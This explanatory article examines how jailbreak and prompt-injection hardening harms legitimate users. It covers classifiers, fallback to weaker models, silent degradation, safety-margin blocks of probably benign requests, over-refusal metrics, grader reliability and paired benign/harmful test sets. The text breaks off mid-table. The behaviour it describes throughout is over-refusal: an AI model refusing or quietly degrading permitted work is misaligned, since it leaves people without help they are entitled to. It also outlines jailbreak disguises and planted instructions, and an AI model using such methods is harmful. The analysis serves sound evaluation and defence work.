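# Measuring the harm that AI security hardening does to legitimate users

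## What hardening is and how it affects people who are not attacking

Hardening an AI system means making it harder to manipulate into doing what its rules forbid. Developers harden chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs in which a model acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) against two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user designs to get past a model's safeguards and obtain a forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do something its user never asked for.

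Neither problem has a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have one, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers therefore layer several imperfect defences. Each layer makes mistakes, and some of them affect people who send benign requests, meaning requests that the developer's written policy allows and that carry no harmful intent. Counting the attacks that get through does not measure this harm, so it must be measured separately.

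### Where the defences act

Refusal training acts inside the model, teaching it to answer acceptable requests and decline the rest. The trained model has to infer intent from wording, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile that inference is. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a technically phrased question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, then refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. The mistake may have been answering the first question, but a model that relies on phrasing can also refuse legitimate users, such as a licensed pyrotechnician who writes bluntly.

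OpenAI's newer method, described by Yuan and colleagues, grades the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer earns a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. When full detail would score badly on safety, the model earns more by offering general guidance. This matters most for dual-use requests, where the answer could help with either legitimate work or an attack. In OpenAI's tests, the method made models safer and more helpful overall, but a user who needs exact figures still doesn't get them when the model offers only general guidance.

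Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the request to the main model, its answer, or both, and can block either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that using one classifier for requests and another for answers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on that 2026 model cover files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services as well as what the user types, so a passage in someone else's document can trigger a block.

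Injection detectors are narrower classifiers that check whether a piece of data contains planted instructions. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, separate them from preventive defences, which alter the prompt or retrain the model so that it finishes the user's task even when the data contains an injection. The distinction matters for measurement because a detector does harm by flagging clean data, whereas a preventive defence can make the model worse at ordinary work without flagging anything. Jia and colleagues found substantial losses of this second kind in models retrained with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign.

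OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that detection filters do not usually catch well-developed injections, because spotting one amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Another kind of hardening therefore limits what an agent can reach or do. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system may ask the user to confirm, or block the transfer and tell the agent to find another way.

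OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for people with sensitive data, goes further by disabling agent mode and deep research, restricting browsing to cached pages, and stopping ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Such limits apply whether or not anyone is attacking, so they can seriously hinder a user even if the system never misclassifies a request.

With fallback, the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a system that sends some flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model but blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

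Action against accounts works across many requests. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, users can temporarily lose access to certain models if suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. A whole organisation can lose access unless it gives each of its end users a separate identifier, in which case the loss may be limited to the user concerned. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

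### What a legitimate user loses

The most obvious loss for legitimate users is a refusal, but counting refusals takes some care. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the machine-readable marker that accompanies a classifier's block. When the model itself declines, the response looks like any other text, so a team that counts only the markers will miss over-refusal, the model's own refusal of a benign request.

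A block can also interrupt an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text as incomplete when this happens, but the company still charges for the input and any text already generated. To make large-scale probing of its safeguards expensive, it also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. A benign user wrongly refused in one of those categories pays without receiving any output. The 2025 classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

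Partial losses are harder to see because the user still receives an answer, though it may be vaguer than the policy required or come from a weaker model. Fallback can also outlast the request that caused it, so one false positive can lower the quality of many later turns that no classifier flagged. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the same block again if the original message is still there. For developers who have enabled fallback on Anthropic's programming interface, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

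Users are notified of those switches, but silent degradation gives them worse output with no sign that a defence caused it. Fortune (2026) reported that this happened at first with some AI-development requests to Fable 5. Users in that position may well blame their own prompt.

Hardening can also delay answers. OpenAI runs additional safety checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models, and users wait for the answer while the checks run. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, the checks may temporarily apply to everything it sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to either subject.

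Any of these can leave a task unfinished. An agent can fail a forty-step task because one step is blocked, and a person may give up after two refusals and a long wait. Losing the account is the most complete loss, because the user's harmless work goes with it.

### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no defence

Many defences come down to a yes-or-no decision: flag this item or let it through. Once someone has sorted the traffic into attacks and benign requests, four outcomes are possible. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the defence flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is a benign request that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign request that it lets through. Three ratios follow:

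- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the defence catches
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign requests that it wrongly flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its defence catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate requests.

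| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign requests | about 5,000 | about 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |

The defence flags about 5,950 requests, of which 950 are attacks. Its precision is about 16%, so it stops roughly five benign requests for every attack.

Nothing has gone wrong with the defence. Benign requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one, so a tiny share of them is still a large number. People who judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare the target is commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to detectors of hijacked agents, makes the dependence explicit. If π is the share of traffic that consists of attacks, then

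precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

In the example, π is 0.0001. On a test set where half the samples are attacks, the same defence would have a precision above 99.9%. The share of attacks in published tests is often closer to that test set's than to the service's. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One of their own detectors ranked a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

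The formula also shows that reducing false positives would improve the example defence's precision far more than catching more attacks. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 16% to about 17%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to about 66%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that watches computer networks for intruders. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of rogue agents, provides a rather extreme example. One pattern-matching detector caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. With rogue runs at 8.1% of the total, about 91% of its alerts were false.

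A defence with low precision can still be worth using. The one in the example interrupts only one benign request in 2,000, and 5,000 such interruptions may be acceptable if it stops 950 serious attacks. Some developers go further and, as a safety margin, block requests they know are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the type of interruption. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a callback before a high-value transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

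### Why wrongful blocks stay out of sight

Developers hear about many missed attacks because people gain by reporting them. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers, a single method that would unlock all ten forbidden questions in the test. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. After a later public demonstration, Anthropic paid $55,000 to four successful entrants. Attacks can also leave visible damage, such as leaked data or a forbidden answer posted online. Some attacks surely stay hidden, since a criminal who succeeds has no reason to report it, but developers pay people to look for that kind of failure.

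A wrongly blocked user has little reason to report it. OpenAI asks people whose benign requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support with the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, the request ID if they have one, and a redacted description of the task. A thumbs-down is quicker but does not immediately lift the checks on an account. Rewording the request or opening a competitor's product takes seconds. Often the user could not give a useful report, because the trigger was in a file or search result or because nothing showed that a defence had acted. The developer cannot tell correct flags from wrongful ones in its logs until somebody reviews the content.

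Account bans give a rough idea of how little complaints reveal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans, and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. The bans cover every kind of policy violation, not just attempts at manipulation. Many users who didn't appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules, but others may have thought an appeal was not worth the trouble. The 42,000 reversals therefore look more like a lower bound on wrongful bans than an estimate of them.

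This imbalance in reporting matters more because the usual security score, the attack success rate, ignores benign traffic. A defence that blocks every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero. In the worked example, it would stop 50 more attacks a day than the real defence, but also about 9,994,000 more benign requests. The false positive rate is also inadequate on its own, because a system with no defence gets a perfect score. Jia and colleagues therefore insist on testing both effectiveness against attacks and usefulness in ordinary work. Anthropic's prototype classifiers were a milder case of blocking too much. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but the system refused so many harmless queries, and cost so much to run, that Anthropic thought it might not be practical to deploy.

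## Deciding what counts as a wrongful block

A false positive rate depends on choices a team makes before counting. The team must decide which requests were benign, which answers count as refusals, what to divide the count by, and whether to count requests, sessions or people. Reasonable teams can choose differently and get figures from the same day's traffic that differ by a factor of a hundred.

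### The line between allowed and forbidden

Cybersecurity is a hard test for any written policy, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts the cybersecurity requests that reach its Fable 5 model into four categories:

- Prohibited use includes writing ransomware, stealing data and evading detection software. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block all of it, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques.
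- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Professionals do this daily, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it has reason to trust.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction".
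- Benign use includes debugging, patching, log analysis, security training and even reverse engineering of malware. Anthropic does not intend to block any of it.

Many of the blocks on low-risk and benign work fall within the safety margin, the set of probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, which may unlock requests inside the margin but not the more harmful ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

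A harmless user may be blocked because the classifier made a mistake, because the developer set it to block borderline requests as a safety margin, or because the developer's policy forbids the request. A better classifier would reduce the mistakes. Narrowing the safety margin without improving the classifier would let more attacks through. Improving the classifier will not help a user who objects to the policy, because the classifier is blocking what the developer meant to forbid.

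Fable 5's limits on AI development show the difference between a disputed policy and a false positive. After objections to its hidden restrictions, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible, which would still leave them in place. Anthropic now has a refusal category for requests that could help develop competing models, and acknowledges that benign machine-learning work can trigger it too. The same category code therefore covers a block on someone building a rival model, which enforces a policy they may dispute, and a block on a student training a small spam filter, which is a false positive.

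The definition of "wrongful" can greatly change the number of wrongful blocks counted. Suppose Fable 5 blocks three people who mean no harm, and the first two people's requests fall inside the safety margin.

| Blocked request | Wrongful if the classifier departed from its intended setting? | Wrongful if the policy allows the request? | Wrongful if the user meant no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a payment form | No | Yes | Yes |
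| Looking for a common vulnerability in one's own code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing an exploit under contract | No | No | Yes |

The total could be zero, one, two or three. It would be one if a strict reader counted only requests on the benign list, since Anthropic says only that it expects to allow "many" low-risk requests.

It seems best to count a block as wrongful by default if the written policy allows the request. If only blocks that departed from the intended setting counted, a developer could make false positives disappear by widening the margin. Counting every block of a well-meaning user would go too far the other way, because it would blame the classifier for the policy's decisions. Even under the default, a developer can reduce its false positives by forbidding more. It helps to publish the policy alongside the rate, show margin blocks as a separate part of the total, and tally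 complaints about the policy separately.

Developers sometimes use "false positive" for both accidental and deliberate blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) first uses the term for cases where a classifier fires on content outside its scope, which tuning should avoid. It later applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose.

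What counts as a wrongful block also changes over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the biology classifier's rules in August 2026 to allow more benign uses, such as interpreting lab results. Blocking a question about a blood test was therefore intended in June but would probably have been a mistake in September. In cybersecurity, finding a given vulnerability counts as high-risk only while other widely available models can't find it, so a competitor's release can change the correct label. Each label therefore needs a date and a policy version, and a comparison across a policy change needs both sets of requests labelled under the same rules.

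Whether a block is wrongful can depend on who sent the request as well as what it says. OpenAI, for instance, invites security teams to apply for more permissive models. Under such a scheme, the policy may allow an approved user's request for an exploit and forbid an identical one from someone else. A reviewer who sees only the prompt can't tell whether the policy allows it, and needs an "undetermined" label to avoid guessing.

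### Requests, sessions, tasks and users

Classifiers usually judge one request at a time, but people care about whether they can finish what they are doing. If a defence wrongly blocks each benign request with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.05% of requests are wrongly blocked, a session of 40 requests has about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful block. An agent that makes 200 model calls to finish one job has about a 9.5% chance. Someone who completes one 40-request session on each of 20 working days has about a 33% chance over the month, so a rate per user means little without the period it covers.

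Errors usually cluster. The file or phrase that set off a classifier tends to stay in the conversation, and Anthropic warns developers that continuing without resetting the context will lead to more refusals. People also keep working on the same subjects, so someone who analyses malware one day will probably be analysing it the next.

If a system wrongly blocks 500 of a million benign requests, divided into 25,000 sessions of 40, independent errors would affect about 495 sessions, or 2%. If the blocks came in runs of ten, each within one session, they would affect only 50 sessions, or 0.2%, but each of those users would lose a quarter of the session. Since 500 blocks can affect at most 500 sessions, clustering can't raise the share of affected sessions above 2%, but it can lower that share a great deal while making each case worse.

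The effect can be much larger for particular groups. Suppose the same 500 blocks fall at random within the 1% of sessions that involve security work. Those 250 sessions contain 10,000 requests, so 5% of their requests are wrongly blocked, while the rate for the whole service is still 0.05%. About 87% of these sessions will have at least one wrongful block.

Which unit to report depends on the harm. Counting blocked requests is convenient for tuning a classifier, but it exaggerates the number of separate problems when users retry. Someone who rewords a blocked question three times and never gets an answer has had four requests blocked but lost one task. For an agent, the task is usually the better unit, because a single block can waste all the work before it. Where a defence restricts whole accounts, as some of OpenAI's safeguards do, the team should count wrongly restricted accounts. If the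 team logs identifiers for the request, session, task and account, it can compute all of these rates from the same data.

### What to divide by

The flag rate is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide which flags were right. It mixes correct and wrongful flags, though. With π again standing for the share of traffic that consists of attacks,

flag rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

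In the earlier example of a service with 10 million daily requests, the defence flagged about 5,950, a flag rate of roughly 0.06%, and its false positive rate was 0.05%. The two rates are close only because attacks were so rare that most flags were wrong. If every flag had been correct, the false positive rate would have been zero at the same flag rate. When attacks are a tiny part of the traffic, the flag rate is in effect an upper limit on the false positive rate for benign traffic as a whole.

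It sets no such limit for a particular kind of work. If 100,000 of that day's benign requests concerned security, and all 5,000 false positives were among them, the false positive rate for benign security work was 5%. The share of flags that were wrong was 84%, which is one minus the precision but is easy to mistake for a false positive rate. A report could correctly give the same 5,000 wrongful blocks as 0.05%, 5% or 84%, depending on the denominator.

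In Anthropic's testing, its August biology update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Many of the fallbacks that disappeared must have been wrongful, given how broadly the original classifier blocked. But the 85% covers all fallbacks, including correct ones. To calculate the change in the false positive rate, a reader would need to know how many benign biology requests there were and how many of the fallbacks were wrongful before and after the update. Estimating how many were wrongful requires people to review a sample.

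A count of wrongful blocks also doesn't show how often benign requests are blocked unless the total number of benign requests is known. When Anthropic reports "low volumes of false positives" in the categories where it charges for refusals, the classifier may be accurate, or few benign users may ask about those subjects. In a category with only 100 benign requests a day, 20 wrongful blocks a day would be a low volume but a very high false positive rate of 20%.

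Flag rates also depend on users' behaviour. A wave of attacks raises the flag rate even if the defence hasn't changed. If security researchers get frustrated at being blocked and leave for a competitor, the flag rate falls, which makes the service look better.

Fallback to a weaker model also makes degraded answers easy to undercount, because later turns that go straight to that model record no new refusal. If one block is followed by nine such turns, the log records one flag in ten requests, although the weaker model answered all ten. To measure the share of benign requests that received a degraded answer, a team has to count every turn the weaker model served.

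### Deciding whether an answer is a refusal

Over-refusal comes as ordinary text, so a person or program has to check the answers. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method, measuring over-refusal on five benchmarks with a filter of rejection words.

Phrase lists go out of date as models change how they word refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026. A list that relied on apologies would miss most of the newer refusals and could show a fall in over-refusal when only the wording had changed. Lists can also misclassify answers as refusals. For a related calculation, Lu and colleagues treated "No," as one possible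 refusal, but a correct answer to a yes-or-no question can begin the same way.

Labeling answers only as "answered" or "refused" also handles evasive answers poorly. OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects, uses three labels: direct answer, direct refusal, and indirect refusal, which means avoiding the request without openly declining it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign one of these labels to each answer and counted both kinds of refusal as over-refusal.

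Even careful graders disagree about what counts as a refusal. For example, an answer might warn that something is illegal and suggest a legal alternative without explicitly refusing. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) would probably classify this answer as a refusal, because its rules count answers that offer a safe alternative as refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes annotators marking such answers as non-refusals, and notes that these answers can cause disagreement.

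The sensible test for a benign request is whether the user received what they asked for. Li and colleagues label answers as full, partial or no compliance by what they deliver, because models sometimes refuse and then do the task anyway, or agree and then don't do it. The "partial" label also separates out vague answers, which a two-way grader would have to count as either compliance or refusal.

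Several recent papers checked automatic graders against human judgements. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had three people label answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. They compared those labels with the results of phrase matching and of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested a majority vote of three model judges, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the shared verdict of two.

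| Grader | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching (Joad and colleagues) | Each of three annotators | 84.1–87.6% |
| WildGuard (Joad and colleagues) | Each of three annotators | 88.0–94.9% |
| Human annotators (Joad and colleagues) | One another | 89.7–95.3% |
| One model judge, GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | Settled human labels, 100 answers | 95% |
| Three model judges (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*) | Human majority, 50 answers | 90% |
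| Two model judges (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) | One annotator, 89 answers | 91% |

The rows use different answers and labelling rules, so they can't be used to rank the model judges. For example, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* chose answers because they were likely to cause errors, but left out 11 on which its two judges disagreed. In the XSTest comparison, phrase matching is clearly the weakest method and WildGuard comes close to a human annotator.

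Joad and colleagues also give higher figures, 90.0% for phrase matching and 96.3% for WildGuard, but these leave out the roughly 11% of answers on which the annotators disagreed. With those included, WildGuard matched the majority on 89.5%, which implies that it matched on only about a third of the disputed answers. Most of these seem to be partial compliance, such as a reply that disclaims expertise in pest control but offers general help with bed bugs.

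Raw agreement can flatter a grader. If a model answers 99% of benign requests, a program that always prints "answered" will agree with a human 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the useless program would score. Li and colleagues' judge scored 0.857, and the three-judge panel scored 0.80.

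The direction of the errors matters more here than their number. All five of the panel's mistakes in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* were answers that it wrongly called refusals, as were seven of the eight mistakes in *Door-in-the-Face Requests*. The samples are small, but a bias in this direction is especially harmful when real refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 1% of benign requests, and a judge catches every refusal but also mislabels 2% of proper answers. The measured over-refusal rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the apparent refusals will be the judge's errors. A team can fix much of this by having people reread everything the judge calls a refusal, which should be a small share of benign traffic.

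A second model judge may not catch a mistake that both judges make. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, two judges agreed closely in every language tested, with kappas of 0.86 or more. Native speakers also mostly agreed with the main judge, except in Telugu, where kappa fell to 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the team could review those prompts before concluding that the judge was bad at Telugu in general. Model judges can also refuse to classify answers because of their content, as Li and colleagues' judge did for 0.5% of answers.

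Human labels have limits too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, one author labelled all 100 answers, so the comparison can't show whether another reader would have agreed. Training seems to improve agreement. Li and colleagues' two coders agreed on every compliance label after three rounds of practice and discussion, but their prompts were all harmful and may have produced clearer refusals than XSTest's mix of safe and unsafe prompts.

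These graders alone can't establish whether a refusal was wrongful. That also requires a label on the request, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the model's response.

### Logging blocks and refusals separately

A refusal rate that combines a classifier's blocks with the main model's refusals doesn't show which one needs fixing. Retuning the classifier or retraining the main model can reduce only that component's errors.

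Monitoring that watches only for errors will miss classifier blocks. Anthropic's API returns an error code only when input fails validation. It reports a classifier's block as a successful response, and batch jobs list it under "succeeded". Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes these blocks easier to identify by giving them their own stop reason and storing the policy category with it. If a fallback model then answers the request, the log also needs the names of both models, because the reply will otherwise look normal and the block won't be visible.

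Researchers sometimes discard requests that a safety filter blocks. Li and colleagues left out the 2% of requests blocked this way when they analyzed how models word refusals. That made sense for their question, but a study of over-refusal that did the same would miss part of the harm. Scoring a block as a wrong answer is the opposite error. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falling from 93.18% to 55.56% when safeguards interfered. The lower score reflects what a user of the protected system would get, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

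A classifier that blocks requests before the main model responds can also hide the model's own over-refusal. Of 100 benign requests that the classifier blocks, the model might have refused 30 anyway, so removing the classifier would help with only the other 70. The team can measure this by running the blocked benign requests through the main model in a test environment with the classifier switched off.

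## Building paired test sets of harmless and harmful requests

A test set needs both harmful and harmless requests, because either kind alone can make a bad defence look good. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested a small Mistral model that fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts. It also fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones, so it scored well on the safe prompts because it refused few prompts of either kind.

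The harmless and harmful requests also need to resemble each other. Almost any model can tell a request for a bomb from a request for a cake, so passing that test is weak evidence of how it will treat a demolition engineer. Over-refusal mostly affects people whose requests look like attacks, and ordinary benchmarks contain few such requests. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals.

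*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading ordinary benchmarks can be. It tested jailbreak defences in diffusion language models, which refine a whole draft answer in repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. Two of the defences were Self-Reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the user's request, and RPO, which appends a learned suffix meant to help the model resist jailbreaks. The figures below are for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Attack success is averaged over nine sets of harmful prompts, and the ordinary items are science questions, maths problems and programming tasks.

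| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary items refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0% | 12.22% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| Hazimeh and colleagues' detector | 3.31% | 0.74% | 15.56% |

On XSTest, Self-Reminder raised refusals by 8.34 percentage points and RPO by 16.11, which is 15 and 29 extra refusals in a sample of 180 prompts. A team that checked only the ordinary items would have missed this, because both defenses looked almost harmless there. RPO even looked less harmful than Self-Reminder on those items, but it refused more of XSTest's safe prompts and let more attacks through. The detector, which reads the model's internal state before it generates any text, stopped far more attacks than either and added only six refusals, so better protection doesn't have to mean more over-refusal.

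### The main request sets

XSTest's 250 safe prompts cover ten kinds of harmless request that resemble dangerous ones, with 25 prompts for each. Some use a dangerous-sounding word in an innocent sense, such as killing a Python process. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a dangerous term, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's private details. Röttger and colleagues then changed as few words as possible to make unsafe counterparts, turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". There are only 200 of these because, in the four categories on discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones.

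Röttger and colleagues read every answer and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Testing both safe and unsafe prompts let them measure how a protective system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) affected each. Adding one to the Mistral model raised full refusals of unsafe prompts from 23.5% to 87.5%, and of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 that used violent words in a harmless setting such as a game. They suspect that such models react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

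To build OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had one language model write toxic requests and rewrite each as five milder ones, then had three other models vote on which rewrites were safe. This produced 80,000 supposedly safe prompts. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset, chosen because at least three of the largest or newest models refused them. OR-Bench also includes 600 toxic prompts. Among 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more safe ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings). However, the toxic prompts aren't paired with the safe ones, so OR-Bench can't show whether a model can tell a harmful request from a harmless version of it.

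Several handmade test sets pair harmless requests with harmful ones. SGXSTest, part of *WalledEval* (2024), has 100 pairs about Singaporean culture. Two native Singaporeans wrote the pairs and a third checked them. TwinPrompt, from *TwinBreak* (2025), adds a harmless twin to each of 100 harmful prompts from an older benchmark. *TwinBreak* reworded each twin until Llama 2 answered it, which probably removed some of the phrasing that causes over-refusal.

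TwinPrompt can still detect that some models refuse harmless requests. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for harmless twins that a safety-trained model refused but its counterpart without safety training answered. They found at least 30 for one safety-trained model and only five for another.

Newer sets concentrate on specialist fields. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about risks to national security and public safety, each with its own yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Each prompt also has a benign twin, so a developer can report results on both kinds of prompt, as the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) does. With its standard system message, Palmyra x6 scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety on the adversarial prompts and 96.4 for helpfulness on the benign ones.

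*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses triples instead of pairs. Each of its 47 triples applies the same protein-design task to a human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated microbes. Fixed rules applied to public databases assign the three risk levels (benign, borderline and dual-use). Automatic checks look for differences in length or technical vocabulary that could reveal the risk level.

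### Harmless requests worded like attacks

Attackers often disguise a harmful request with role play, a hypothetical or an invented persona. A defence trained on such attacks may learn to refuse any request disguised this way, even a harmless one. WildJailbreak, a large set of plain and disguised requests, therefore includes harmless requests with the same disguises.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused these 17.5% of the time. It refused about 9% of the prompts in all four attempts. If every prompt had carried the same risk of refusal, only about 0.1% would have been refused all four times. About half of the refusals therefore came from prompts that the model refused every time, which suggests that particular phrases or subjects trigger refusals.

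A team can isolate the effect of disguising a request by writing it in four versions: plain harmless, disguised harmless, plain harmful and disguised harmful. If the defence answers the plain harmless version but consistently refuses the disguised one, the disguise is responsible. Without the plain version, the team couldn't tell whether the disguise or the subject triggered the refusals.

Some benign requests sound harmful even when stated plainly, and FalseReject collects questions of this kind. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses it with four other benign sets and two harmful ones to distinguish models that have become better at refusing harmful requests from models that just refuse more requests overall.

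### Building a set step by step

Published sets can't match every developer's policy, so a team will usually need pairs of its own.

1. Start from the written policy. For each act it forbids, find the closest act it allows. Published labels may not fit. XSTest counts a question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film as safe, but Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably refuse requests with fictional settings to shut out simple jailbreaks. If the policy allows a request that the developer blocks as a safety margin, the label should record both facts.

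2. Write minimal pairs that keep the topic and most of the wording but change the act. "How can I read my girlfriend's texts without her finding out?" asks for help with spying. "How can I find out if my girlfriend is reading my texts?" asks for help with detecting it. A defence that reacts to the shared words will treat both the same way. Some twins drift too far from the line to be useful, like the pair in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) that turns a bomb into a cake. Twins that announce good intentions are also too easy. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse harmless prompts with an explicit protective purpose, but refuse about 18–20% of more ambiguous ones. The question about the girlfriend's texts should therefore not mention protecting anyone's privacy.

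3. Have at least two people who know the field label each request without seeing how any model answered it. A third can settle disagreements, and the team should set aside pairs that remain in dispute. Expertise matters here. When Cui and colleagues checked labels for OR-Bench, experts passed 8% of toxic prompts as safe, compared with 16% for the vote of three models. Human workers without that expertise also did worse.

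4. Hold some pairs back from everyone who trains or tunes the defence. Twins and reworded copies should stay together, or a near-copy of a test item may end up in training. The data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts for FORTRESS but put only 500 in the public set. Weidener and colleagues also froze their prompts before testing any model, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

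5. Run the old and new defences on the same pairs, several times each, with the system prompt and classifiers that users will encounter. The system prompt can matter enormously. On a 36-prompt subset of RefusalBench, changing it moved refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage points for three models from other companies, but by no more than 7 points for two Anthropic models.

6. Report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests together.

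7. Refresh the set as the policy and users' work change, but keep a fixed core so that results remain comparable. New pairs shouldn't come only from requests that the old defence wrongly refused. On such a set the old defence gets the worst possible score, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

### Reading the results

Suppose a team runs 200 held-back pairs through its old and new defences and gets these results:

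| | Old defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused only the harmful request | 161 pairs | 153 pairs |
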